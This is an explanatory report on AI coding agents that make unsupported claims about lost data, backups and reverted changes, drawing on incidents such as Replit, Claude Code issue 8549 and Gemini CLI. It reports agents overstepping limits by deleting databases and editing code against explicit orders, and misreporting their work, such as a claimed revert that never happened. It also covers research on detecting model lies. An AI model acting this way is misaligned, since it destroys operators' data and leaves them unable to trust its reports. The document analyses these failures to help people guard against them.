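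Those statements are inconsistent. If the files were in an unknown location, someone with wider permissions might have found them, and an agent that can't search the rest of the disk has no evidence that they aren't on it. The conclusion may still have been true. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a command that moves files one at a time can give each file the folder's intended name, so each overwrites the one before and only the last survives. ITPro reports that the data was destroyed and mentions no recovery. If that is right, the agent's claim was correct but unsupported.

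### What an operator stops doing

Suppose the boat-hire firm's agent tells the owner on Tuesday afternoon that the 12,000 customer records "cannot be recovered". The snapshot from 2 a.m. that day is still in the hosting dashboard, but the owner believes the agent and so doesn't open the dashboard or write to the hosting company.

At 2 a.m. on Wednesday, the hosting company takes its next snapshot, which contains an empty customer table. That morning the owner loads the March export, with its 9,000 customers, into the live database. The deleted rows may still have been on the disk, but the database can overwrite them with the new ones. Staff then start retyping the other 3,000 customers from old invoices, which will take 150 hours at three minutes each.

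By the following Tuesday, the host has discarded the snapshot that held the records of 11,988 customers. The dashboard still shows a full week of snapshots, but all of them were made after the deletion. If the owner contacts the hosting company now, its staff may truthfully answer that they have nothing older. The agent's claim that the data was gone for good was false when the owner heard it, but it became true because the owner acted on it for a week.

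If the owner had found the snapshot on Friday, recovery would still have been possible but more complicated. The table would have held 9,000 customers with details from March, hundreds with retyped details, and a few new sign-ups. Someone would have had to decide, record by record, whether the snapshot or the live table had the right address.

An operator may believe an agent's wrong claim that data is gone because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely on a computer's advice or prompts in place of other information they have. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it monitored better. Those with it missed events it failed to point out, and followed its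 wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

Lemkin's reaction looks similar. He took the agent's word about the rollback even though Replit's documentation contradicted it and he had just spent a day complaining about the agent's false reports. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew about AI, he would have challenged the claim and found that it was wrong. The comparison is loose, because the people in the simulator had the correct readings in front of them, while an operator has to know that a backups page exists and open it.

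A confession may also make an agent's other claims more convincing. Lemkin's agent had just admitted, correctly and in detail, that it had deleted his database against orders. People tend to assume that someone who admits that much is honest about the rest, so "I destroyed everything" can sound equally candid. That claim still needs its own evidence, because the run record shows the deletion command but may contain nothing about the backups.

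The phrase "can't be recovered" covers two situations that NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, replaced by a new edition in 2025, treats separately. The guide classifies incidents by the effort that recovery takes. It uses "not recoverable" only when recovery is impossible, such as when someone has stolen sensitive data and posted it publicly. It calls the recovery effort "extended" when the time to recovery is unpredictable and the organisation needs outside help. PocketOS was in the "extended" category all weekend, and the boat firm is in it from the deletion until the hosting company answers.

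Another NIST publication, the *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), tells investigators to work on copies of files and to block writing to a disk while they copy it. A small firm with a hosted database can't unplug the disk, but it can follow the same principle by stopping the app and the agent from writing to the database, asking the hosting company to preserve the disk and its snapshots, and doing any rebuilding in a separate database.

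Stopping the agent matters because it may otherwise keep trying to fix things. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, but an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes the damage worse.

The documented cases are little guide to how often operators give up on recoverable data. Lemkin tried the rollback despite what the agent had told him, Crane pressed Railway in public, and Grigorev paid for support. Each learned that his data was recoverable only because he kept trying. An operator who believes the agent, rebuilds by hand and lets the snapshots expire has no reason to suspect that the agent was wrong about recovery, and so no reason to report it.

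### The cost of one more attempt

The owner's decision can be put in numbers, all of them invented. Suppose recovering the customer table would be worth $50,000 to the boat firm, and that asking the hosting company costs $200 in support fees and the owner's time. If p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, it is worth making when

p × $50,000 > $200,

which means when p is above 0.4%. Giving up is justified only if the chance of success is lower than 1 in 250.

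An agent's claim that data is gone is rarely reliable enough to push the chance of recovery that low. Suppose the data is recoverable in 100 of 200 incidents like this one, and the agent says "gone" in all 100 unrecoverable cases and in 10 of the recoverable ones. Of the 110 owners who hear "gone", 10 could still get their data back, assuming the hosting company can find any data that still exists. That is a chance of about 9%, more than twenty times what is needed to justify a $200 attempt. For the answer to justify giving up, the agent would have to make this mistake in fewer than about 1 in 250 recoverable cases.

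The $50,000 should be the value of recovery over the best alternative, which is often less than the data is worth. If the firm could rebuild nearly everything from invoices, and the snapshot would save it only $5,000 of labour and errors, the attempt needs a 4% chance of success to break even. Recovery also saves less as the rebuilding goes on, because it can't give back the hours staff have already spent retyping.

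The cost of an attempt includes whatever the firm loses while it waits. If the owner closes the booking site for three days to protect the disk, and each day costs $2,000 in lost business, the attempt costs $6,200 and is worth making only if the chance of recovery is above 12.4%. If the hosting company can copy the disk for $100 so that the site can reopen at once, the total falls to $300 and the required chance to 0.6%.

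The owner can use the same rule to decide when to stop. Suppose the hosting company has searched and found nothing, and a specialist offers to look for traces of the old rows in the copied disk for $3,000. At that price, the attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 6% chance of success. If the specialist thinks 2% is realistic, the expected value of the recovered data is only $1,000, so the owner should decline, even though nobody has shown that the data is unrecoverable.

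The calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, but some attempts do. On Railway, restoring a backup removes every newer one, so an owner who tries an old backup could lose a better one. Listing the snapshots or opening a support ticket is safe and should come first. Neither step requires a good estimate of p, because almost any honest guess is above 0.4%.

### When the data really has gone

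Sometimes there is no copy left. The Railway customer whose bookings vanished with a single database command learned that the company's disaster backups did not cover the loss. A hopeful answer from an agent would have harmed someone in that position. Crane's customers had drivers at the counter on Saturday morning. If he had told them to wait because Railway probably had a copy, they would have had nothing to work from that day. If Railway had then found nothing, they would have lost the weekend as well as the data.

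False hope can also delay telling people about the loss. A rental firm that expects its reservations back on Monday may wait until then to tell customers that their bookings have disappeared, and some customers will arrive before they are told. If an agent says "your host may have a copy" after every deletion, even when the host's documentation rules this out, users will also learn to ignore the statement.

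At first, operators can rebuild and try to recover the data at the same time. The boat firm can load the March export into a separate database and take bookings from it while the hosting company searches. The owner can also set a time, say noon on Thursday, for staff to start retyping if nothing has been found. If the snapshot turns up on Wednesday, the firm has lost very little. Otherwise, the retyping, which was always going to take 150 hours, starts less than two days late.

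A good negative answer makes clear to the operator which recovery methods it rules out. The reply on Railway's forum explained why the company's safeguards didn't apply to that customer's loss. This ruled out recovery through those safeguards, but the customer could still keep trying with the database's own files and log.

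## Wrong claims that a backup exists or a change was undone

An agent can also give false reassurance by reporting a backup that could not restore the data or by saying it has undone a change that is still there. It might tell the boat firm's owner, before anything has gone wrong, "I've backed up the customer table, so it's safe to change it."

An agent's claim that a backup exists can be false in several ways. The backup command may have failed, leaving no file. The file may be empty, or contain only the first 1,000 of 12,000 customers because the export had a row limit. It may be complete but out of date. It may be in a folder the agent is about to clear, so that one command deletes both the original and the copy. Or the supposed backup may be a link to the original or a synchronised replica rather than a separate copy.

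There are even fewer well-documented cases of these claims than of wrong claims that data is lost. Users who report a failed backup usually describe what happened to their files and seldom quote what the agent told them beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether the agent falsely claimed to have made a backup or made a bad one. Many failures probably also go unnoticed because people never need most of their backups.

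### Backups that disappeared with the original

In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, a programmer describes telling Claude Code to remove a file from a project's entire Git history. The agent created a branch called `backup/pre-history-rewrite`. A Git branch is only a name that points to a commit, so creating one doesn't copy any files. The agent then ran `git filter-repo`, a tool for rewriting history, with an option that skips the tool's safety checks. The tool rewrote every branch, including the backup, and deleted the old commits. Seven of about 32 commits remained.

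The agent discovered this itself when it saw that both branches now pointed to the same commit. It promptly reported that "the backup branch was rewritten too", a claim the evidence supported, and asked the programmer to decide what to do next. The branch's name was misleading, though, because it would have reassured anyone who saw it in a list and didn't know what the tool does to branches.

The programmer had never uploaded the code anywhere else, but Claude Code's logs contained the text of the files the agent had written and the commands it had run. Most of the files were restored within a few hours. The programmer then spent three days building a tool that replays the logged commands to rebuild the Git history. In tests on three projects whose originals were intact, it succeeded in eight of nine runs. The tool works only for projects that Claude Code created from start to finish. In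 new instructions to the agent, the programmer recommends saving a full copy outside the repository before any rewrite.

Git normally stores a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project, so the history offers little protection if an agent deletes the whole project. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relayed a developer's claim, in a Reddit post since deleted, that Claude Code had removed 48,218 files from a live project. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written a clean-up script that failed to recognise certain Windows links and destroyed the local Git history along with the working files. Such a link makes a folder appear in a second place without copying it, so a script that deletes files through the link deletes the only copy. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS had a similar problem on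 a larger scale, because deleting the database also removed the backups they could see.

Sometimes an agent's backup routine causes the damage. In *AI assistant deleted entire directory via recursive backup loop*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that an agent had saved each backup inside the folder it was backing up. Each new backup therefore contained the earlier ones, until the file paths grew too long for Windows. The user lost the working folder and valued the lost work at about $100,000. Another Cursor user had asked for a backup of one project every 15 minutes. According to *Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent*, the agent instead moved or synchronised an entire drive of more than 100 GB into a cloud folder. Neither is a reliable backup, because moving files creates no extra copy and a synchronised folder usually passes on deletions.

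### Originals mistaken for copies

An agent may also delete original files because it mistakes them for a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a case from August 2026 in which a developer asked an agent running Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. The agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and deleted the developer's profile folder, believing it was the misplaced backup. The developer said the agent then replied, "Sorry, typo." It was apparently using a Unix-style command line, where the Windows path `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`, and mistook the unfamiliar path for a temporary backup.

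The only source for this story is one Reddit post, and its details don't quite agree. The developer wrote that the whole drive was gone, but the deletion command named only the profile folder. If the account is right, the agent assumed, without saying so, that this folder was a copy and that deleting it would lose nothing. It could have checked the folder's creation date, since a folder older than the backup can't have been created by the backup.

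In *Agent deleting files*, a Cursor user with two copies of an application folder asked the agent to confirm that one was complete so that the other could be deleted. The agent proposed a deletion command, the user clicked to run it, and both copies disappeared. The agent may have been right that the folder the user meant to keep was complete, but that would have justified deleting only the other one.

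Users sometimes suspect that an agent assumed a backup existed without being told of one. *Human Responsibility in AI Collaboration* describes how Claude Code, asked to tidy an R script of more than a thousand lines, read the first 215 and overwrote the file with only those. The author wondered whether it had assumed that the rest was saved elsewhere, but there was no backup. The case is weak evidence that the agent held a false belief about backups, because it would have done the same thing if it had mistaken the 215 lines for the whole script.

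### "I have reverted it"

An agent that reports that it undid a change can often check this with its own tools by comparing the current file with the earlier version.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a September 2025 report from Claude Code's public issue tracker (issue 8549). A developer had asked the agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to patch a live service on the hosting platform Cloudflare Workers, with the instruction "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed the service's configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said that it had "reverted" the file and that `git diff`, a command that lists changes, showed "no changes", but the changes were still there. Code that the agent had added elsewhere also crashed the production system, which needed an emergency rollback. The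 developer reported losing several hours to the agent's mistakes.

Al Hasan and Biswas classify the false report as "deception", their term for claiming to have done or investigated something without evidence of it. The term describes a pattern in the output, and they make no claim about the model's intent. The developer wrote that the agent "didn't complete the revert", so it may have started one.

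Even if `git diff` had returned nothing, that would not have proved that the agent had undone its edit. By default, the command compares the files with Git's staging area, which holds the changes prepared for the next commit. If the agent had already staged or committed its edit, the command would have shown nothing. It is unclear from the developer's account whether the agent misread a real result or never ran the command. To support its claim, the agent needed to compare the configuration file with the version from before its first edit, and then check that the service started.

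An agent that tries to undo its own change can also erase the user's work. In the post *I tracked the Claude Code claim-vs-reality gap for 192 hours*, yurukusa summarises issue 57463, in which an agent tried to undo its own faulty search-and-replace. It used a Git command that discards every uncommitted change in the files it is given, so it also erased hours of the user's edits. The post promotes the author's handbook on such failures and is a weak source, but Waghmare and Sufi produced the same kind of loss in their experiment with text files.

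### How a false reassurance causes a loss

A wrong claim that a backup exists can cause a deletion, unlike a wrong claim that data is gone, which does its harm afterwards. Suppose the boat firm wants to reorganise its customer table. The agent says it has saved a backup and proposes to delete the table, create a new one and reload the customers. The owner approves the deletion only because the agent says there is a copy. If the backup file is empty, the owner finds out only when the reload fails.

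The claim can also delay recovery. Suppose the agent has already deleted the customer records by accident and tells the owner that last night's backup is in the project folder. The owner is busy, so they take bookings on paper and plan to restore the table the following week. Eight days later, the owner opens the file and finds the March export, with 9,000 customers. The hosting company's snapshot from the morning of the deletion, which held 11,988, had expired the day before.

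In the worst case, the false backup replaces a real one. Suppose the March export is called `customers_backup.csv`. Five minutes after the deletion, the agent makes a fresh backup by exporting the empty table under the same name, then reports that the backup is up to date. The export ran and the file's date is correct, but the 9,000 customer records in the old file have been overwritten.

If an agent falsely reports that it has restored the configuration file, the operator will search for the fault in the code, the hosting platform or the network instead. They may also make further changes that build on the file, which makes the original change harder to undo later.

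### How reliable a backup claim has to be

The owner can avoid relying on the agent's word by paying for a restore test before the table is deleted. Suppose the test takes $100 of someone's time, and losing the customers without a copy would cost the firm $50,000. Both figures are invented. Let r be the chance that the backup is good, given that the agent says it is. Deleting at once saves $100 but carries an expected loss of (1 − r) × $50,000, so it is worthwhile only when

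(1 − r) × $50,000 < $100,

which means when r is above 99.8%. At exactly 99.8%, one such deletion in 500 goes wrong. Over 500 deletions the firm saves $50,000 on tests and loses $50,000 in data.

An agent that is usually right can fall well short of this threshold. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 backups fail and the agent always reports success. Its claim is right 98% of the time, and each deletion that relies on it saves $100 but carries an expected loss of $1,000. If the agent instead reads the output of the backup command and notices 90% of failures, it reports success 9,820 times and is wrong in 20 of them, so its claim is about 99.796% reliable, still just below the threshold. If it notices 95% of failures, it is wrong in 10 of 9,810 reports of success, or about 0.1%, and the owner can reasonably skip the test.

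Deleting now is worthwhile only if r, the reliability of the agent's claim, exceeds 1 − s/L, where s is the saving from deleting now and L is the loss if the backup turns out to be bad. For old records that the firm has only a 5% chance of ever needing, the expected loss without a copy falls to $2,500, and 96% reliability is enough. The threshold falls to 80% if the owner has already restored the 2 a.m. snapshot into a separate database, because the firm would then lose only the records of its twelve newest customers if the backup were bad, worth perhaps $500 in labour and annoyance.

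Showing that an agent meets the higher standard takes a lot of evidence. If an agent made 100 backup claims and all of them were right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Ruling out an error rate above 0.2% with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 correct claims in a row under similar conditions. An owner who has watched an agent make a few dozen good backups has far too little evidence, and a $100 test is cheaper than collecting enough.

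### GitLab's missing backups

People make the same mistake without agents. A well-known example is a January 2017 outage at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes it in detail.

The main database had a synchronised copy, the secondary, which had fallen behind under heavy load. To rebuild it, an engineer needed to empty the secondary's data folder, but ran the command on the main database by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped it. GitLab reported at the time that only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left by then. Like the agent in the August 2026 case, the engineer had deleted an original, believing it was a replaceable copy.

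GitLab appeared to have plenty of ways to recover:

| What GitLab had arranged | What its engineers found |
|---|---|
| A daily database backup, uploaded to Amazon's cloud storage | The storage was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots from its hosting provider, Azure | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| The secondary database | An engineer had already wiped it for the rebuild |
| A daily snapshot for loading data into a test system | It was almost 24 hours old |
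| An extra snapshot for the test system | It was about six hours old and usable |

The daily backup had failed because the backup program was from PostgreSQL 9.2 and the database ran version 9.6. The program stopped with an error every time. The system e-mailed error reports, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the right authentication. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups, so nobody noticed. GitLab had also left the Azure snapshots off because it wrongly assumed that its other backups were sufficient.

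GitLab restored its data from a copy that an engineer had made that afternoon for an unrelated test. The copy lacked webhooks, the settings that notify other services of changes, because the process for loading the test system strips them out. The engineers had to recover those separately from the original snapshot. Copying the data back from slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab lost about six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

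Afterwards, GitLab began taking the snapshots hourly. It also planned to automate restore tests, monitor its backups and assign an owner for the safety of its data.

### Whether agents are worse than people

GitLab's engineers believed they had daily backups when they did not, so an agent that says "there's a nightly backup" may be doing no worse than the staff of a well-run company. Recent incidents also involve errors by both agents and people. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described how an agent had reportedly wiped the finished season of a Swedish competition show from a production server. The programme director blamed a failed backup system for the loss, and the producers had to recut the season from the raw footage. TV4, which commissioned the show, attributed the accident to "the human factor".

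The comparison is fair for claims about backups that somebody else set up long ago, but less convincing for issue 8549. GitLab's engineers were wrong about a scheduled job whose warnings never reached them, while the agent was wrong about a file it had just edited, and a single correct check of that file would have exposed the error. People also sometimes say they have fixed something without checking, but an agent can act on its mistaken belief within seconds, before a colleague has had time to question it.

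Agents have some advantages over human employees. The agent that ruined its own backup branch checked the result and reported the problem immediately, which not every employee would do. Agents could also take on dull jobs, such as the regular restore tests that nobody at GitLab was responsible for.

Published incidents can't show whether agents' or engineers' claims are more reliable. Al Hasan and Biswas collected only confirmed failures and point out that such a collection can't show how often agents fail. Nobody files a report when an agent makes a backup and it works. There is also no comparable count of engineers' claims, and a company may be more willing to publicise a mistake by an agent than one by its own staff.

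A controlled experiment could do better by giving engineers and agents the same test systems, access and time limits, then asking them to prepare for a risky deletion and say whether it was safe to go ahead. Some systems would have working backups, so that a participant couldn't get a perfect score by always answering "no". Others would have hidden faults, such as a backup job that fails silently, an export with a row limit, or a backup stored inside the folder due for deletion. Researchers would then try to restore each backup and count how often "yes" was wrong.

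Real backups fail too rarely to produce many errors, so planting faults in half the systems would make the experiment much smaller. It would measure the share of faults that each group catches. Multiplying the share missed by the real failure rate and the number of backups gives the number of bad backups that go undetected, as in the example of 10,000 backups. The researchers should also record how operators respond. If people ask an engineer for proof but accept an agent's claim without it, the agent's mistakes will cause more losses even when both are wrong equally often.

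## Why agents make these claims without evidence

The boat firm's owner can't tell from the sentence "There is no backup" why the agent wrote it. The agent may have listed the snapshots from an account without permission to see them, and got an empty list. It may have worked all afternoon on the assumption that cheap hosting plans don't include backups. It may have had no evidence and written the sentence because the owner asked. Or it may have seen the 2 a.m. snapshot and denied that it existed. The owner should check the dashboard in every case, but whoever fixes the agent needs to know which of these happened.

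### Mistakes, assumptions, confabulations and lies

In the first case the agent made an honest mistake because a tool result was misleading. In the second it relied on an unverified assumption that it could have checked. In the third it confabulated, which means it produced a plausible statement of fact with no knowledge behind it and no intent to deceive. The term comes from psychiatry, where it means filling a gap in memory with a falsehood that one believes, as Willison explains in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*. He thinks even this term implies that a model has too much of a mind, and prefers to warn new users bluntly that ChatGPT will lie to them. That warning may be effective, but "lie" does not accurately describe the first three cases. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adopts the definition of a lie as a false statement by someone who believes it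 to be false, and the agents in these cases did not believe their claims were false.

The run record and a few reruns from the same point can usually narrow down the explanation.

| Explanation | What the run record shows before the claim | What reruns should show |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A tool result that supports the claim at face value | The claim follows the tool result, however the user words the question |
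| Unverified assumption | Earlier steps that already depend on the claim, with no check | The agent drops the claim once it sees a contrary result |
| Confabulation | Nothing on the subject until somebody asks | Details vary between runs or with the wording of the question |
| Lie | Contrary information that the agent has taken in | The agent keeps making the claim while its reasoning or actions rely on the truth |

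The reruns are weaker evidence about whether a model is confabulating than the table suggests. If nearly all the relevant text in a model's training data supports one answer, the model will give that answer on every rerun, even with no information about the specific case.

Lies are the hardest to prove, because someone has to show what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and checked that the hidden belief affected their work. One model noted in its reasoning that the user was female and used feminine forms when translating her sentence into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about her gender. The researchers tested four lie detectors on the 13 models. One detector, a second model that read the reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. That score is partly an artefact, because the researchers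 had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning. The other three detectors, which relied on internal activations or word probabilities, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. An operator who has only the agent's messages will rarely be able to prove a lie.

### Applying the test to Replit

No published account of the Replit case mentions the agent running a command to look for stored versions before it ruled out a rollback. This is only weak evidence against an honest mistake, because Lemkin did not publish the whole session. The agent would have been lying only if it knew that the rollback worked, which is unlikely given Masad's statement that the agent lacked the proper documentation. Exaggerating the damage would also be a strange lie, since it made the agent look worse.

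The agent's claim that the rollback did not cover databases could have been an assumption. Undoing a code change usually leaves a program's database alone, so an agent with no information about Replit might have applied that general rule. The agent's claim to have destroyed every version of the database is best explained as confabulation, because it describes a specific event that never happened and the agent appears to have produced it in answer to a question. *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, from the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, reports that a Replit spokesperson gave essentially the same explanation, blaming "hallucinations".

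The full run record could overturn this explanation. If the agent had queried the stored versions and received an empty list, it made an honest mistake. If it had read Replit's quick-start page earlier in the session, it more likely lied or was simply negligent. Lemkin's complaint that the agent lied about a test is separate, because the agent's own record could contradict what it reported about that test.

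### Missing facts and familiar text

A model that lacks facts about its platform may repeat warnings from the text it was trained on. Tutorials and forum answers warn that dropping a table is permanent. This is true within the database, which has no command to restore the table once the change is final, but the warnings usually don't cover the hosting company's snapshots. An agent that repeats them can end up claiming, without evidence, that no copy of the data survives. This explanation follows from how models learn, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to false claims about recovery.

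Researchers have observed a wider habit among agents of acting before they have the facts they need. *ACCORD* (2026) examined failed runs by agents built on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a simulated household and a set of simulated everyday apps. Some agents found the right note or document but wrote code for an assumed format without opening it. Others did what they could with the functions they had already seen and didn't look for more. The second habit matters more for recovery. An agent that has been working with database commands may conclude that lost data can't be recovered because no database command would restore it, even if the hosting company offers a restore function that the agent could call.

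Factual quizzes give a rough idea of how readily models guess when they do not know an answer. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. A hypothetical model that got 70 of 100 questions right, got 15 wrong and declined 15 would have a guessing rate of 50%, though it got only 15% of all the questions wrong.

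These rates are only indirect evidence about recovery claims. The answer to a quiz question may have been in the model's training data, but no training text shows whether the boat firm has a snapshot from last night. The agent can also run a command to find out, so a model that guesses freely in a quiz may still check when it has tools. Declining to answer is the cautious choice in a quiz. "This can't be recovered" also sounds cautious, but it is a factual claim and can be just as wrong as an invented date.

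Models may also guess because developers grade them in ways that reward guessing. *Training agents to tie claims about recovery to evidence* covers this possible cause.

### Losing track of the system

An agent can also start from facts and later depart from them. In July 2025, Gupta asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* and a report filed there, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename a folder from inside it. It proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

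The command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. Because the new folder did not exist, each file the agent moved overwrote the previous one, leaving only the last. According to Vanlightly, the agent then listed the old folder, saw no files there and declared this stage of the job complete.

That check could not have caught the problem, because the old folder would be empty whether the files had moved safely or overwritten one another. Listing the new folder would have shown which had happened. The agent had started with an unverified assumption and then treated a result consistent with it as confirmation. When Gupta asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in a place that had never existed. Vanlightly calls this "mental model drift" and argues that an agent in this state may do more damage if it attempts the repair.

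The same drift affected what Gemini CLI said about recovery. In the reply that Gupta (anuraag2601) posted in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the agent called the loss irreversible without knowing where the files were. It also missed the one file that should have survived, under the name intended for the folder.

The agent may have carried on past the failed command because it never saw a clear error. It said that the folder command had probably failed silently. Another possible reason is that agents make poor use of results they weren't looking for. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. In a test with simulated apps, more than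 90% of attempts brought up documentation for a command that returned the whole solution, but agents used the command in fewer than 7%.

Some of those agents may have avoided the solution because using it looked like cheating, so the figures probably overstate how often an agent would ignore a line reading "1 snapshot available". But Engländer and colleagues also found that the available tools, the amount of computation and the training data all affected how often agents followed up. An agent that has concluded that the data is gone could easily miss evidence that it isn't.

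### Partial results that look complete

An agent may also report an empty search as proof that no copy exists. A list with some entries can mislead in the same way. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents treat such lists by giving them requests like "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and changing what the search returned. Each of the 16 kinds of request could end in an action that the agent could not undo. Every agent ran 80 times under each condition, with a system prompt that described only its role.

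When two reservations matched, the agent had no grounds for picking one, so it should have looked further or asked. The researchers ran 36 earlier agents and, separately, three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

| Matching reservations | What the search returned | Runs in which earlier agents acted | Runs in which the newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
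| Two | Only the first, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

The earlier agents often went ahead even when the result showed that a second reservation existed. Many cited the count in their reasoning and cancelled the first reservation anyway. The newest models always opened the second record when they saw a count of two, and then never went ahead. When the result gave no sign of a second record, they went ahead as often as if there were only one.

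Better judgement could not have helped them in that last condition, as Zhao and colleagues show with a short proof. Take two situations in which every search the agent is allowed to run returns the same results. Until it asks somebody a question, the agent must be equally likely to act in both, because nothing it has seen differs between them. The proof is about actions, but the reasoning covers statements as well. If the boat firm's agent can't see the hosting dashboard, it is exactly as likely to say "the data is gone" when a snapshot exists as when none does. In symbols,

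P("gone" | snapshot) = P("gone" | no snapshot),

and so hearing "gone" should not change the owner's estimate that a snapshot exists. An instruction to be more careful would make the agent say it less often, but by the same amount in both situations. Only a new source of information, such as access to the dashboard or an answer from the owner, can make the claim informative.

Hidden limits on search tools are common. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the source code of 418 lookup tools, mostly chosen by hand. Of the sampled tools that people connect to working agents and that cap their results, about two in five did not indicate that more records existed. Most caps were ten records or higher, but a cap of ten could still hide older snapshots. If the boat firm's host took hourly snapshots and the agent listed them at 1:30 a.m., the ten newest would date from 4 p.m. to 1 a.m. All would postdate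 the 3 p.m. deletion and contain an empty customer table. Even a careful agent would wrongly report that no usable snapshot existed if it took those ten for the full list.

To measure the harm, the researchers took a standard test in which agents serve a shop's customers and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the shop's search tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The wrong changes stopped when the tool required a street address before returning any account. Agents then completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer had that name and postcode. The simulated user always knew the address and gave it truthfully, so this fix might work less well in a real shop.

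### Repeating what someone else said

Agents also take facts from people, notes and other agents. The owner may write, "We never set up backups, so can you rebuild the table?" An agent that accepts this may report that there are no backups, even if the host makes them by default.

Zhao and colleagues also tested such statements, and found that users' false claims did not always make agents more reckless. In one set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete or deactivate something and said it was empty or unused, but the record showed one item that belonged to it. Among 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true, the false claim reduced the share of runs in which they acted from 67% to 28%. The claim seems to have prompted them to check. When the claim was true, the same agents acted in 95% of runs, compared with 83% when the user made no claim. The newest models never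 acted on a false claim of this kind.

The opposite happened with the claim "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva." The search result gave a count of two, yet the claim raised the rate at which 18 earlier agents acted from 65% to 78%. With or without the claim, agents opened the second record in only a fifth to a quarter of runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents compare a claim with the record they are about to change, but trust claims about other records unless those records are in view. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks differed in several respects.

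Agents may tend to check claims about the records they are working with but not claims about records elsewhere. If so, their claims about whether data can be recovered would tend to go unchecked, because backups are usually kept elsewhere. For example, an agent would tend to check "The customer table is empty" but might say "The March export is the only copy we have" without looking for other copies.

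Models are somewhat more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when the user sounds confident. In *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models built or adapted for using tools. They inserted a plausible but wrong suggestion about which function to call into the models' conversations. The models called the suggested function in 36.3% of cases when the user sounded sure and 27.7% when the user hedged. A misleading policy note in a tool's output had about the same effect as a hedged suggestion, at 27.8%. The models might sometimes have called the function anyway, so these rates are upper limits on the suggestions' influence. The models tested are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

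A note can pass an error from one agent to the next. Suppose the boat firm's agent searches the project folder and writes "no backups found" in its notes. The next day another agent, or the same one after its conversation has been condensed, reads the note and tells the owner that the firm has no backups. The note was based only on a search of that folder, and it doesn't mention that the host was never checked.

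### Accusation and confession

When a user is angry, the agent's replies can become graver with each message, and a claim that everything is lost fits easily into such replies. In the reply that Slashdot quotes, Gupta's agent said its review of the commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". Lemkin's agent rated its own mistake 95 out of 100.

In *Do not yell at the language model*, written a few days after the Replit story spread, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that users cause some of this behaviour. In his account, a model produces plausible text by writing as some kind of person, usually a cheerful and capable assistant. The conversation so far can shift that persona, and the model's own earlier messages shift it strongly. A visible mistake moves it towards an incompetent assistant, which makes more mistakes, so forcing the model to dwell on the error makes further errors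 more likely. He recommends correcting the model matter-of-factly and moving on, starting a new conversation or, where the software allows, going back to the message before the mistake and rewriting it.

Experimental evidence suggests that a model's past mistakes can lead to new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Models were less accurate at the hundredth turn when the history contained more errors, and using larger models did not reduce this effect. However, models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

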